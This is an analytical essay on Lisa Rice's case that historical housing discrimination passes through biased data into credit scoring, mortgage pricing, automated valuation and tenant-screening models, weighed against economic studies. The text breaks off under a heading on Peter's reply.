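# Lisa Rice on how biased data carries discrimination into housing algorithms

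## Background and the first versions of the argument, to 2019

Lisa Rice is president and chief executive of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organisation in Washington, DC. She argues that the software American lenders, insurers, appraisers and landlords use to judge people draws on records of a market that discriminated for most of its history, and that the software will keep discriminating unless its builders work to prevent it. "Biased data in equals biased outcomes," she told a House task force in *Equitable Algorithms* (2021).

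NFHA, founded in 1988, campaigns for fair housing and is the trade association of local fair housing groups, with more than 170 members in early 2024. It lobbies, provides training and files lawsuits. It also sends matched pairs of people of different races to pose as customers, to see whether a business treats them alike. Rice was its vice president when she co-wrote a law review article on credit scores in 2013. She writes as an advocate, sometimes about companies that NFHA has sued.

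### The models and the two legal theories

Rice repeatedly discusses four kinds of model in her testimony. Automated underwriting software recommends whether to approve a loan based on the applicant's credit, income and property data. Risk-based pricing sets the interest rate or fees according to the predicted chance of loss, so two approved borrowers may pay quite different amounts for the same loan. An automated valuation model estimates what a home is worth, mostly from recent sales of similar homes. Tenant screening companies sell landlords reports or scores that rate rental applicants on their credit, eviction and criminal records.

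Developers build most such models in roughly the same way. They collect past cases whose outcome they know (whether the borrower repaid, or what the house sold for), find which recorded facts correlate with each outcome, and use those facts to score new cases. Even if race is not among the facts, the scores will differ by race if the facts that correlate with default also correlate with race. Rice and her critics disagree mostly about whether that difference is an injustice, an accurate reflection of unequal circumstances, or both.

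Rice uses "AI" broadly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Housing* (2024), her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, she traces AI in lending back to the credit application scoring algorithm that Fair, Isaac and Company, now FICO, developed in 1958. Much of her early evidence concerns this older kind of scoring.

Two federal statutes govern the field, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers lending of all kinds. Lawyers bring claims under them on two theories. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. NFHA tested for this in car loans in 2017, and Rice described the tests to the House in *Missing Credit* (2019). At eight Virginia dealerships, a White tester and a better-qualified non-White tester asked about the same vehicle within 24 hours of each other. In 62.5% of the tests,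 the non-White tester got the more expensive offer. Eight dealerships are too few to show how common the practice is, but the design isolates it well, because the better-qualified customer should have had the better price.

Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Suppose a bank refuses every mortgage below a certain amount. Where homes in Black neighbourhoods sell for less, the rule turns away more Black buyers, even though nobody at the bank has looked at anyone's race. The bank may defend the rule by showing a business need for it, and the other side may answer that a less discriminatory rule would meet the same need. Rice and Swesnik (2014), in *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring on Communities of Color*, list minimum loan values among the practices that replaced open exclusion. They note that all eleven federal appeals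 courts to consider the theory had accepted it under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court also accepted it in 2015, but the federal government turned against it in 2025. Nearly everything Rice says about algorithms depends on the theory, because disparate treatment is hard to allege when a model is not given anyone's race.

### The history behind the data

Rice starts her history in the colonies, which granted White settlers land seized from Native tribes. The part most relevant to lending begins in 1933, when Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) as part of the New Deal to refinance the mortgages of people about to lose their homes. HOLC staff later mapped neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities and graded them from A, coloured green, to D, coloured red and labelled "hazardous". The word "redlining", which means refusing or limiting credit in a neighbourhood because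 of who lives there, comes from these maps. Rice's 2019 example is a district of Los Angeles that was 2% Black and received a D. The surveyor also noted Mexican and Japanese families and "subversive racial influences".

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured private lenders against default. According to Rice and Swesnik, buyers with insured loans could put down 10%, where a third had been customary, and take up to 30 years to repay. But in its underwriting rules, the FHA warned against "inharmonious racial groups". It also recommended restrictive covenants, clauses in deeds that kept Black people from buying or occupying a house. It went on favouring developers who used these covenants after the Supreme Court had ruled against their enforcement. According to Rice, under 2% of the more than $120 billion in mortgages that the government backed between 1934 and 1962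 went to people of colour.

In what Rice calls the dual credit market, banks cluster in mostly White areas, while payday lenders, check cashers and other high-cost lenders cluster in areas of colour. In *Separate and Unequal*, her testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 13 April 2021, she cites an analysis by the property site Trulia that found 35% fewer mainstream lenders in communities of colour than in mostly White ones, and twice as many alternative lenders. Income does not obviously explain the pattern, since a Standard & Poor's analysis she cites found that majority-Black areas with median incomes above $100,000 were as likely to lack a bank branch as low-income areas.

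Rice stated her thesis most sharply in the same testimony. Civil rights law forbade lenders and landlords to consider race in a decision, she told the senators, "But we left the structures of inequality in place." The Fair Housing Act did not end segregation, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act did not end the dual credit market. On this view, a lender can fully obey the rule against considering race and still reproduce the old pattern, because the pattern is now in the addresses, the bank branches and the credit files. A model trained on those files reproduces it too, and does so very consistently.

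### Did the FHA adopt the HOLC maps?

The link between the HOLC ratings and the FHA's programme has come under serious challenge, and Rice's wording of it has become stronger over the years. In the law review article, the ratings "informed" the programme. In 2019, Rice described the FHA as "building off" them. In a written statement to a Senate forum on AI in October 2023, Rice (2023) wrote that the FHA adopted the maps, together with race-based policies, as the basis for its underwriting decisions.

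In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) tested whether that could have happened. The FHA had destroyed its records of where it insured loans, so the researchers went to county land registers in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, where they recovered more than 16,000 loans that the HOLC made or the FHA insured. They placed each loan on the later HOLC map and looked up the borrowers in the census.

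The HOLC's maps came too late to have guided most of its own loans or the FHA's first insurance decisions, which is strong evidence against the usual story. The HOLC began mapping in the late summer of 1935, when it had already made 90% of its loans. The FHA was insuring mortgages in all three cities by the spring of 1935, but the HOLC finished its maps of them only in 1937 and 1938. The FHA was already avoiding the areas that the HOLC would later colour red, and its pattern of insurance hardly changed once the maps existed.

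The two agencies also served different borrowers. In Baltimore, Black people were 4% of homeowners but about 10% of the HOLC's borrowers. In Greensboro and Peoria, their share of HOLC borrowers was close to their share of homeowners. Over its first five years, the FHA insured 25 loans to Black borrowers in Baltimore, one in Greensboro and none in Peoria. It was apparently willing to insure loans to Black buyers where segregation was complete. Eleven of the Baltimore loans went to Morgan Park, a well-off and rather isolated suburb built for Black residents, with covenants that kept White people out.

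The FHA also had its own sources. New Deal relief agencies had surveyed housing block by block in 152 cities by the end of 1935. In January 1935, the FHA published a study of all 1,167 blocks in Peoria to see whether such data could be used to rate neighbourhoods for risk. On a surviving FHA map of Greensboro, the researchers found an unexplained red pencil line across the middle of the city, and nearly every loan the agency insured there was on one side of it.

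The study, which Fishback and colleagues published in the *Journal of Urban Economics* in 2024, covers only three cities, so its findings may not hold nationwide. The HOLC also gave the FHA three or four copies of its maps sometime between 1937 and 1940, and the researchers think the FHA very likely used them to check its own work. They do not clear the HOLC of prejudice. Other studies have examined the maps' long-run effects, including one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cited by Rice in 2019, that found lasting declines in home ownership, house values and credit scores in the lower-graded areas. Fishback and colleagues accept that the pattern persisted but doubt that the maps caused it. The NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021) summarises related work by Fishback and others, which gives the maps a moderate role in entrenching segregation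 that already existed.

If Fishback and colleagues are right, Rice's sentence about adoption misstates how FHA underwriting began, but most of her point still holds. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), a short account of the same research, concludes that federal redlining was real and came largely through the FHA. Even the senior Republican at her 2021 Senate hearing, Toomey (2021), treated FHA redlining as common knowledge. Her argument about data depends on federal policy having steered good credit by race for decades, which it did, and not on whether that policy came from a particular set of maps.

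A second qualification matters more for the dual credit market. Fishback and colleagues point out that savings and loan associations kept lending in places where the FHA would not insure mortgages. Exclusion from the best loans was close to total in their three cities, but some mainstream credit remained available.

### Insurance scores and the Prudential case

NFHA's first fights over scoring concerned insurance. In the 1990s and early 2000s it brought complaints and lawsuits against Prudential and other insurers. In *How Invidious Discrimination Works and Hurts*, Rice (2021) lists the four practices at issue from a Washington federal court's 2002 ruling on Prudential's motion to dismiss. Prudential tied its fuller coverage to a home's age and market value. It had largely stopped selling homeowners' policies in the District of Columbia. It divided territory into rating zones that, NFHA alleged,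 followed racial lines, and it used credit scores to decide who could buy a policy.

Only the last of these is a scoring system in the modern sense, though the first works in a similar way, as a neutral rule that has the greatest effect where houses are old and cheap. Rice counts Prudential among NFHA's early settlements. The 2002 decision was on a motion to dismiss, so it addressed whether the complaint stated a valid legal claim and did not settle whether the scores had discriminated.

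Insurers usually answer such charges by saying that the scores predict claims. Rice and Swesnik cite two government studies in reply. By their account, a 2004 study by Missouri's insurance department found that race was the single best predictor of a person's insurance score. They also read a 2007 Federal Trade Commission report on car insurance as finding that the scores were a proxy for race. The Commission itself agreed that Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average, but it judged the scores effective predictors of claims and found that they acted as a proxy for race only to a small extent.

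Rice and Swesnik also object that a correlation is not a cause, and that by the insurers' logic one could price policies by star sign. The comparison is weak because an insurer needs a correlation that holds up in next year's claims, which nobody has shown for star signs. The lending part of their article addresses the harder question of whether predictive power is enough to justify using a predictor that is itself partly a product of discrimination.

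### Credit scores, factor by factor

Rice and Swesnik's main complaint is that a credit score measures the loan as well as the borrower. They compare it to a driving test in a car with bad brakes, where an examiner who counts the fallen cones correctly still learns little about the driver. They then go through the five categories that make up a FICO score. The company publishes the weight of each category but not the formula.

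Their best evidence concerns payment history, which counts for 35% of the score. A 2010 study by Lei Ding and colleagues matched similar low- and moderate-income borrowers across two portfolios, one of low-cost fixed-rate mortgages and one of subprime mortgages, which are more expensive and meant for people with weak credit. The subprime borrowers defaulted four to five times as often. Matching can only balance what the researchers could observe, but it is hard to explain so large a gap by hidden differences between the borrowers alone. In 2005 and 2006, about 54% of Black borrowers and 47% of Latino borrowers received subprime loans, compared with 17% of White borrowers. By one analysis, 41% of the subprime loans made in 2004 went to people who would have qualified for a prime rate.

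Amounts owed make up 30% of the score. This category includes how much credit a borrower has available, so people to whom banks have offered little credit may score worse. Length of credit history makes up 15%. Older accounts help the score, but only if a lender has reported them, and payday lenders do not report loans that customers repay on time. New credit, at 10%, includes recent applications. Lenders turn down Black applicants more often, so these applicants may have to apply to a second and third lender. FICO makes some allowance for people who shop around within a short period, and Rice and Swesnik concede that they do not know whether borrowers of colour shop over longer periods. The types of credit used make up the last 10%, and an account with a finance company can count for less than one with a bank.

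For the scoring factors other than payment history, the case is mostly inference from who has access to which lenders. FICO's secrecy makes better evidence hard to get. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show how many points a borrower loses as a result.

Rice and Swesnik also argue that the scores do not predict risk adequately. They cite a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of subprime loans, in which serious delinquency doubled between 2005 and 2007 among borrowers scoring 500 to 600 and almost quadrupled among those above 700. These figures show that lenders who trusted high scores in those years trusted them too much, but not that the scores had stopped ranking borrowers correctly, since a rate can quadruple from a low base and still be the lower of the two. The claim about fairness does not depend on this one, because a ruined payment record may predict trouble quite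 well and still be poor evidence of how the same person would have managed a decent loan.

### From scores to data: 2019

By the time Rice testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 26 February 2019, she had shifted her criticism from the scoring formula to the data it used. She titled one section "Data is Not Innocuous" and objected that credit bureaus record a late payment the same way whether the loan was fair or predatory, and that a credit report has no place for a consumer to note that a lender discriminated. Her later testimony centred on how missing and tainted records affect a model.

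Rice did have numbers for the gap in credit scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had examined the scores of about 200,000 people and found that the median was at the 34th percentile in majority-non-White zip codes and the 52nd in majority-White ones. Her account predicts such a gap, but one would also appear if the scores accurately recorded differences in income and wealth. Rice would say that policy caused the differences in wealth. That is largely true, but the criticism then applies to more than credit bureaus.

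Rice recommended that credit bureaus suppress negative entries that may result from discrimination or fraud, and refuse negative information from any creditor that does not also report positive information. She also wanted them to include rent payments, which appeared in fewer than 1% of credit files. Companies that build scores, she argued, should test them for disparate impact and adopt less discriminatory alternatives. The first remedy would be hard to carry out because someone would have to decide which missed payments were the lender's fault. It had worked on a small scale, though. Rice and Swesnik had already described how fair housing groups in the early 2000s sometimes got a predatory loan deleted from the victim's credit report as part of a settlement.

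The Facebook case ended a month later, with a settlement in March 2019. NFHA and several of its member groups had sued because the company let advertisers of housing, jobs and credit choose their audience by traits such as race, national origin and gender. As Rice describes it, Facebook agreed to move such advertisements to a separate portal with limited targeting, build a page where any user could search all housing advertisements, and let the plaintiffs test the system. Rice told the Senate forum in 2023 that this litigation made it "even more clear" that technology was the new frontier of civil rights. After the lawsuit, NFHA set up a division for what it calls responsible AI, with its own researchers and engineers, under the scientist Michael Akinwumi.

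It is a slightly odd case to have had that effect, because the fault lay in a menu that let advertisers exclude people, not in data, and the remedy was to remove it. Rice's argument about learned bias applies better to the software that decides which users see an advertisement once the advertiser has paid for it. If men have seen more of a certain kind of advertisement, they will have clicked on more of them, and the system may treat those clicks as a sign of interest and show them still more. To address this problem, the settlement required only that Facebook engage academics and civil rights groups to study it.

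## 2021 to 2023: how credit data carries past discrimination into lending models

In testimony to the House task force on 7 May 2021, Rice described several ways a model can discriminate, including the advertising loop. The testimony is her fullest account of the problem, which she divides into risks in the data and risks in the model. Four mechanisms matter most for lending.

### Four mechanisms

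The simplest way credit data carries past discrimination into lending models is by leaving people out. A model learns only from the people in its data, and Rice argues that people of colour are disproportionately missing from credit files. Payday and similar lenders do not report on-time payments, so someone who borrows only from them and always repays may have no credit record. Mainstream lenders also reject applicants of colour more often, and nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have repaid. Rice expects that a model will either be unable to score these people or score them as riskier than they are.

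Rice had argued in 2019 that predatory lending may taint the records that do exist. In 2021 she extended this argument to lending software, which treats a lender's misconduct as evidence that the borrower is a risk.

Rice's third complaint is that companies do not test their models. A developer may set a model the wrong goal or overlook a correlation that disadvantages one group, and only testing would reveal the mistake. Testing requires data on race, which developers may lack because they are unsure whether they are allowed to collect it. Rice distinguishes between using race to make a decision, which she accepts may be inappropriate, and using it afterwards to check how the decisions affected different racial groups.

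Rice also describes feedback loops, in which a model's output changes the data that later trains it. Her clearest example is predictive policing, where past arrests lead to more police in Black neighbourhoods, and more police make more arrests. In her lending example, Black and Latino borrowers tend to live where there are fewer banks, so they compare fewer offers, and pricing software built to maximise profit may detect this and charge them more. That could well happen, but it is not yet a loop, because the higher price does not obviously make anyone compare fewer offers. Blattner and Nelson (2021) describe a better example in *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of credit scores dated two days before the testimony. People who cannot get credit today build no credit record, which makes it harder for them to get credit later.

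### An invented example

In a made-up example, two groups of 1,000 borrowers repay equally well. Group A borrows from banks, which report every payment. Group B borrows from finance companies that report only missed payments. However, 100 of Group B's reliable payers also have a bank credit card, so the credit bureau has a record of their on-time payments.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid on time | 900 | 900 |
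| Missed payments | 100 | 100 |
| Good payers with a credit file | 900 | 100 |
| Bad payers with a credit file | 100 | 100 |
| Share of files that are bad | 10% | 50% |

Developers train a model on these 1,200 files to predict who will miss a payment. The files do not record anyone's group, but people in group A usually have several accounts on file and people in group B have one. Half of the single-account files show a missed payment, so the model predicts a 50% risk for the next applicant from group B with one account, although the true rate in the group is 10%. The other 800 good payers in group B get no score. The model will look accurate if the developers check it against the same files, and they would need payment records from outside the bureau to discover the mistake.

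Now suppose all lenders report everything, but group B's lenders charge so much that 200 of their customers miss payments. A model trained on these files will predict a 20% risk for group B. That prediction will be accurate for those expensive loans, and wrong only if it is used to forecast how the same people would manage a cheaper loan.

Rice's phrase "tainted data" covers two different problems. Poor credit records can cause a model to add an error of its own, which better records would remove. A model can also accurately pass on an inequality that already exists. Much of the disagreement between Rice and the economists who study mortgage lending comes from treating these problems as one.

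### The wording in 2023

In May 2023, Rice told Jo Ann Barefoot, host of the Barefoot Innovation Podcast, that the industry had built its scoring, pricing and screening systems on data from an unjust market and "we pretended that the data is pristine". She said people believe a decision must be fair because a machine makes it.

Near the end she conceded that traditional credit scores and underwriting software are "highly predictive" when tested on the loans held by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. She said they are much less predictive for people outside the financial mainstream. This claim is narrower than the one in her 2021 testimony, that all the technologies used in housing and credit contain bias, and it is much easier to test.

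In 2021 Rice described the mathematics as "neither good nor bad", but in her written statement to the Senate AI forum in October 2023 she called it "not good, bad, or neutral", which echoes a maxim about technology by the historian Melvin Kranzberg. She did not explain the change, and her argument otherwise stayed much the same. She still traced the harm to historical data and careless design, and still recommended mathematics as a way to find and correct bias. The newer wording fits her point about testing somewhat better, since somebody has to choose what a model will optimise, and that choice can favour one group.

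### The $765 million overcharge

In both years Rice said that Black and Latino borrowers overpay for mortgages by $765 million a year. The figure comes from a 2019 working paper that Bartlett, Morse and colleagues published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022 as *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*.

The design is clever. When a lender sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the buyer takes on the risk of default and charges a fee for it, which depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of that fee table cost the lender the same in credit risk. If one of them pays a higher interest rate, credit risk cannot be the reason. The researchers matched records of borrowers' race to records of their loans and compared borrowers within cells. In the 2019 version, Black and Latino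 borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

An early draft put the total at $250 million to $500 million, according to MReport's *Are Algorithms Biased?*. The published version, released in January 2022, puts it at over $450 million, about 40% below the number Rice uses, so she was using a superseded figure in her October 2023 statement.

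The findings on online "fintech" lenders, which rely on algorithms, also changed between versions. In the early draft, the extra charge was almost the same at fintech lenders (5.3 basis points) as at lenders overall (5.6). The 2019 version found that fintech lenders discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. In the published version, Bartlett and colleagues found similar gaps at both kinds of lender on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps at fintech lenders on some FHA loans.

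None of the versions supports Rice's statement to the Senate forum that the $765 million was "due to discriminatory automated mortgage pricing systems". The total covers all lenders, including those whose loan officers set prices in person. Her 2021 testimony attributes it to risk-based pricing, which is also wrong, because the study was designed to measure the gap that remains after accounting for the price of risk. The research does support the claim that moving to algorithms has not eliminated that gap.

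### How many people have no score

Rice's figures for people missing from the data need updating too. In January 2024 she said one-third of Black and Latino people had no credit score, and in December 2025 she said 19 percent of Americans as a whole had none.

The second number matches a 2015 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which estimated that 11.0% of adults were credit invisible in December 2010, with no record at a national credit bureau, and another 8.3% had a record too thin or old to score. In June 2025 the CFPB published *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025). The original data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Including them lowers the invisible share for 2010 to 5.8% and raises the share with unscorable records to 12.7%, so the total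 barely changes.

Rice's figure of 19% was about right for 2010, but by December 2020 the share of adults without a credit score was 12.5%. That included 2.7% who were credit invisible and 9.8% who had a credit record but no score.

Kambara gives no breakdown by race, so the correction cannot directly confirm or refute the one-third figure. A rough calculation suggests the figure is too high. Black and Latino people make up a little under 30% of American adults. If a third of them had lacked a score in 2020, they would have accounted for more than nine percentage points of the 12.5% of adults without one, and only about 4% of everyone else could have lacked a score.

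The correction supports Rice's argument in one respect. Many of the people it reclassified from "invisible" to "unscored" had files containing only closed accounts or unpaid debts in collection. Files with only an unpaid debt closely resemble those of group B in the example above.

### Do Black and Latino borrowers pay more?

The best-known reply to Bartlett and his co-authors is that they looked at only part of the price. Borrowers can pay "discount points", each an upfront fee of 1% of the loan, to get a lower interest rate, or they can take cash from the lender at closing in return for a higher rate. A borrower short of savings may prefer the cash and the higher rate, and somebody who looked only at interest rates would think the lender had overcharged.

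In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) examined interest rates, points and fees on FHA-insured home purchase loans made in 2014 and 2015. Black borrowers paid rates about 8 basis points higher than White borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid about 10 basis points more. With controls for credit score, place, week and lender, the gap was 2 to 3 basis points. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid fewer points, enough to offset the difference in rates, and lenders offered all groups the same trade-off between points and rates. Fees did not differ by race.

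This is strong evidence about FHA loans in those years, but it applies less directly to the $765 million, which Bartlett and his co-authors calculated from a different kind of loan. Bhutta and Hizmo also found that lenders earned about $130 more on the average loan to a Black borrower, because customers who want low upfront costs get somewhat worse deals, whatever their race. They could not rule out that lenders steer some borrowers towards such loans, but thought this unlikely.

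An FDIC study of later loans, from 2020, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid roughly six basis points more than White borrowers on conventional purchase loans, which have no government insurance. According to National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance*, they also paid more in points, although they received more cash back from lenders. A preference for low upfront costs doesn't fully explain this pattern, because it should have led them to pay less in points.

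In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) examined nearly four million standard purchase loans from 2018 and 2019. Both are economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. Black borrowers paid 17.8 basis points more than White borrowers before any controls and 0.4 more after controls for credit score, debt and down payment. For Hispanic borrowers, the same controls reduced the gap from 21.2 to 9.6, and comparing customers of the same lender reduced it further to 2.0. Differences between lenders therefore accounted for most of the Hispanic gap that credit risk could not explain. This roughly fits Rice's account of the dual credit market, although the economists did not examine why Hispanic borrowers ended up at those lenders. Some gap remained among borrowers who paid no points.

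The unexplained difference in interest rates within a single lender is now small. A gap of one or two basis points adds a dollar or two a month to the payment on a $200,000 loan.

### Who gets turned down

The gap in approvals is much larger. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data on nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders rejected about 18% of Black applicants, a rate 9 percentage points higher than for White applicants. The data also included the automated underwriting software's recommendation for each application. By law, this software cannot consider race or neighbourhood.

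The researchers then tried to explain the gap. Among applicants with the same automated recommendation, it shrank to 4.3 points. When they also controlled for credit score, debt, down payment, income, lender and place, it fell to 2 points. For Hispanic applicants, the remaining gap was 1 point. A study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants after similar controls.

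Even the last 2 points may not be discrimination. The unexplained gap was close to zero at the least strict of the 100 largest lenders, and it grew as lenders got stricter with applicants in general. That pattern would fit if strict lenders care about something missing from the data, such as cash savings, that Black applicants have less of. In their study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unequal treatment of similar applicants explains little of the gap, and that tougher enforcement of fair lending law could do little to close it.

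Lewis-Faupel and Tenev interpret similar numbers less favourably. Among the standard purchase loans they studied, the Black-White gap in rejection rates was 8.4 percentage points, which fell to 2.7 after they controlled for credit score, debt, down payment and lender. Lenders rejected 5.3% of White applicants for these loans, so a Black applicant with the same recorded finances at the same lender was about 50% more likely to be rejected. They also calculated that a missing factor as informative as the credit score would not be enough to remove the remaining gap, but they do not claim to have measured discrimination.

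The two studies nearly agree on the size of the remaining gap. Bhutta and his co-authors have the better evidence about its cause for Black applicants. The software itself recommended against these applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than the recorded factors could explain, so the record was evidently missing something relevant. That difference was near zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so the explanation is weaker for them.

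Neither study tests Rice's main claim, however, because both hold the credit score constant. If the score carries the effects of past discrimination, holding it constant hides those effects. Black applicants' scores were about 40 points lower on average. Bhutta and colleagues also find that if lenders had simply followed the software, which cannot use race, the gap between Black and White applicants would still have been about 9 points, nearly the whole difference. They say that differences in recorded risk come partly from discrimination elsewhere, for example in the labour market.

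### What default rates can show

Some economists would ignore approvals and look at defaults. The idea goes back to Gary Becker in the 1950s. If lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard, those they approved would be unusually safe and should default less often than White borrowers.

In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a Philadelphia Fed working paper, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) followed 39 million mortgages made between 2004 and 2021. Within two years, 8.3% of Black borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind, compared with 2.3% of White borrowers.

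Average default rates can't show whether lenders demand more of Black applicants, though. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. If most approved White applicants have a risk near 2% and most approved Black applicants a risk near 6%, the Black borrowers will default about three times as often, even though the same rule applied to everyone. A fair test should compare people who were only just approved. Elzayn and colleagues looked for such borrowers by finding pairs of nearly identical applications, probably from the same person, that one lender approved and another rejected. Black borrowers in this group also defaulted more often, which counts against the idea that lenders demand more of them.

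In the same data, among people who applied more than once, got a loan and did not default, Black borrowers were 6 percentage points less likely to have had all their applications approved. Good borrowers had a harder time getting approved if they were Black, even though borderline Black borrowers were riskier. The paper compares six definitions of fairness, and they conflict, as earlier mathematical work had shown they generally must. Default is also an imperfect measure of what a lender cares about, since the government bears much of the loss on most mortgages.

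At every credit score, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers with the same score, so on average the scores made them look safer than they were. A machine-learning model that used many more facts, but not race, erred in the same direction. Rice had expected models to make underserved people look riskier than they are, as happens to group B in the invented example. Her expectation appears to be wrong for people who get mortgages, but it may still hold for people with thin credit files or none, few of whom ever get one.

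### Noisier scores

A credit score can be accurate on average for a group but still predict poorly which of its members will default. Blattner and Nelson studied this using the credit records of 50 million people. They included rejected mortgage applicants by checking whether those people later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. A widely used score performed 7% to 9% worse for minority and low-income applicants on a standard measure of how well a score separates people who default from those who do not.

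They then asked whether the model or the data was at fault. Neither training a separate model for each group nor using more advanced machine learning helped much. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, accounted for about half of the gap in accuracy. This supports Rice's first mechanism and her remark on the podcast that the models work less well outside the mainstream. It offers less support for her hope that testing and redesigning models would fix much, at least while the models use the same files.

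Imprecise credit scores hurt applicants who would have repaid. If a lender cannot tell which members of a group are likely to repay, it has to judge them all by something close to the group's average. Blattner and Nelson estimate that if scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else, the gap in mortgage approvals would shrink by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals would go to people whom lenders now turn down even though lending to them makes economic sense. The rest of the gap would remain because the calculation keeps the existing differences in default rates between groups.

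## 2022 to 2024: home valuation and tenant screening

On 29 March 2022, the House Financial Services Committee held a hearing on racial bias in home appraisals. In her written statement, *Devalued, Denied, and Disrespected* (2022), Rice applies her argument about credit records to records of home sales. In the committee's transcript, also titled *Devalued, Denied, and Disrespected* (2022), the California Democrat Brad Sherman separates two complaints that the other speakers often treated as one. One is that an appraiser marks down a particular house because a Black or Hispanic family lives there. The other is that homes across a neighbourhood are worth less because of who lives in it.

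Rice had six stories of biased appraisals. In one, a Black woman in Indianapolis received an appraisal of $110,000. After she put away her family photos and asked a White friend to pose as her brother, the next appraisal was $259,000. Tobias Peter of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank, testified alongside Rice. In *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*, Peter (2022) accepts that some appraisers are biased but says that news stories are not a representative sample. AEI had studied more than 240,000 refinancing loans for which it knew the borrower's race, and found such bias uncommon.

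An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a home's value without access to the photos on its walls, which is a large part of its appeal. In her January 2024 Senate testimony, Rice acknowledged that an AVM may be faster, cheaper, more consistent and less prone to bias than a person. Her objections mostly concern the second complaint.

### One house, two sales

Appraisers usually price a home from "comparables", recent sales of similar homes nearby. They adjust each price for differences, such as an extra bathroom, and settle on a value. Fannie Mae tells them to take comparables from the same neighbourhood when possible. A typical automated valuation model (AVM) does much the same with more sales, and its inputs include location but not race. It uses past prices to estimate how much each feature adds to a home's value, then adjusts the nearby sales accordingly and combines them.

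Rice's first objection is that a model that learns from local sales will "repeat the undervaluation" of homes in neighbourhoods of colour. She argues that low prices there date from the 1930s and that nobody corrected them.

In a hypothetical example, a house in a Black neighbourhood would sell for about $240,000 because years of scarce credit and wary buyers have held down prices there. An identical house in a White neighbourhood sells for $300,000. A buyer offers $255,000 for the first house, with 10% down. The automated valuation model (AVM) bases its estimate on nearby sales and returns $240,000. The lender will lend 90% of the lower figure, so the buyer now needs $39,000 in cash instead of $25,500. The buyer can't raise it, so the seller accepts $240,000, and that price becomes a comparable sale for valuing the house next door.

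Five years later, prices everywhere have risen by 20%. The AVM values the house at $288,000, and it sells for that. The identical house across town sells for $360,000. Although nobody considered race in either sale, the gap is still 20%, and in dollars it has grown from $60,000 to $72,000.

The example depends on a low valuation pulling down the price, and Peter cites evidence that it often does. In research he quotes, a low appraisal raised the chance of a downward renegotiation to 55.8%, and to 79.9% when the appraisal fell 7% to 8% short of the agreed price. He presents this as a benefit to buyers, who avoid overpaying. It does benefit them, but it also turns a low valuation into a low sale price for the next model to learn from. Rice replied, as a homeowner, that she did not want her own property undervalued.

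This loop has limits. A buyer with enough cash can ignore the valuation, and a few such sales will pull the model's estimates up. Peter also cites a study by Amir Kermani and Francis Wong, which found that homes owned by minorities appreciate as fast as other homes unless the owner is in financial distress. That finding counts against Rice's suggestion that algorithms may amplify undervaluation, but it is consistent with the simpler claim that they preserve it, since both houses in the example appreciated at the same rate.

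### The 23% and the 250%

Rice's main evidence that such a gap exists is a 2018 study by Andre Perry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution. It found that homes in neighbourhoods that were half Black were worth roughly half as much as homes in neighbourhoods with no Black residents. After 23 controls for home features and neighbourhood amenities, homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were still worth 23% less than those in neighbourhoods with few or no Black residents. The difference came to about $48,000 a home, or $156 billion in all.

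As Rice's statement notes, the study took its data from homeowners' own estimates in a census survey and figures from the property site Zillow. The study did not use appraisals. Yet when Representative Ayanna Pressley attributed the $48,000 to "appraisal bias" and asked whether it pointed to systemic racism in the industry, Rice agreed. The figure is evidence about the market value of homes, but it cannot show how much appraisers add to or subtract from that value.

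By 2024, Rice was using a much larger figure from a November 2022 report by the sociologists Junia Howell and Elizabeth Korver-Glenn. The report, which does draw on appraisals, found that in 2021 appraisers valued homes in White neighbourhoods nearly 250% higher than similar homes in similar Black neighbourhoods, and nearly 278% higher than those in similar Latino neighbourhoods. Howell (2023) wrote that the researchers had assumed amenities and socioeconomic status would explain most of the inequality, but found that they did not.

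The 250% figure is hard to reconcile with the Brookings estimate of 23%. A home valued 250% higher is worth three and a half times as much, so the home in the Black neighbourhood is valued 71% lower. Even if the phrase means two and a half times as much, the gap is 60%. Either gap, after controls, is larger than the one Brookings found before controls. The studies cover different years and use different data, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Rice cited the 250% without comment, but the 23% is the safer figure to quote.

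### Peter's reply

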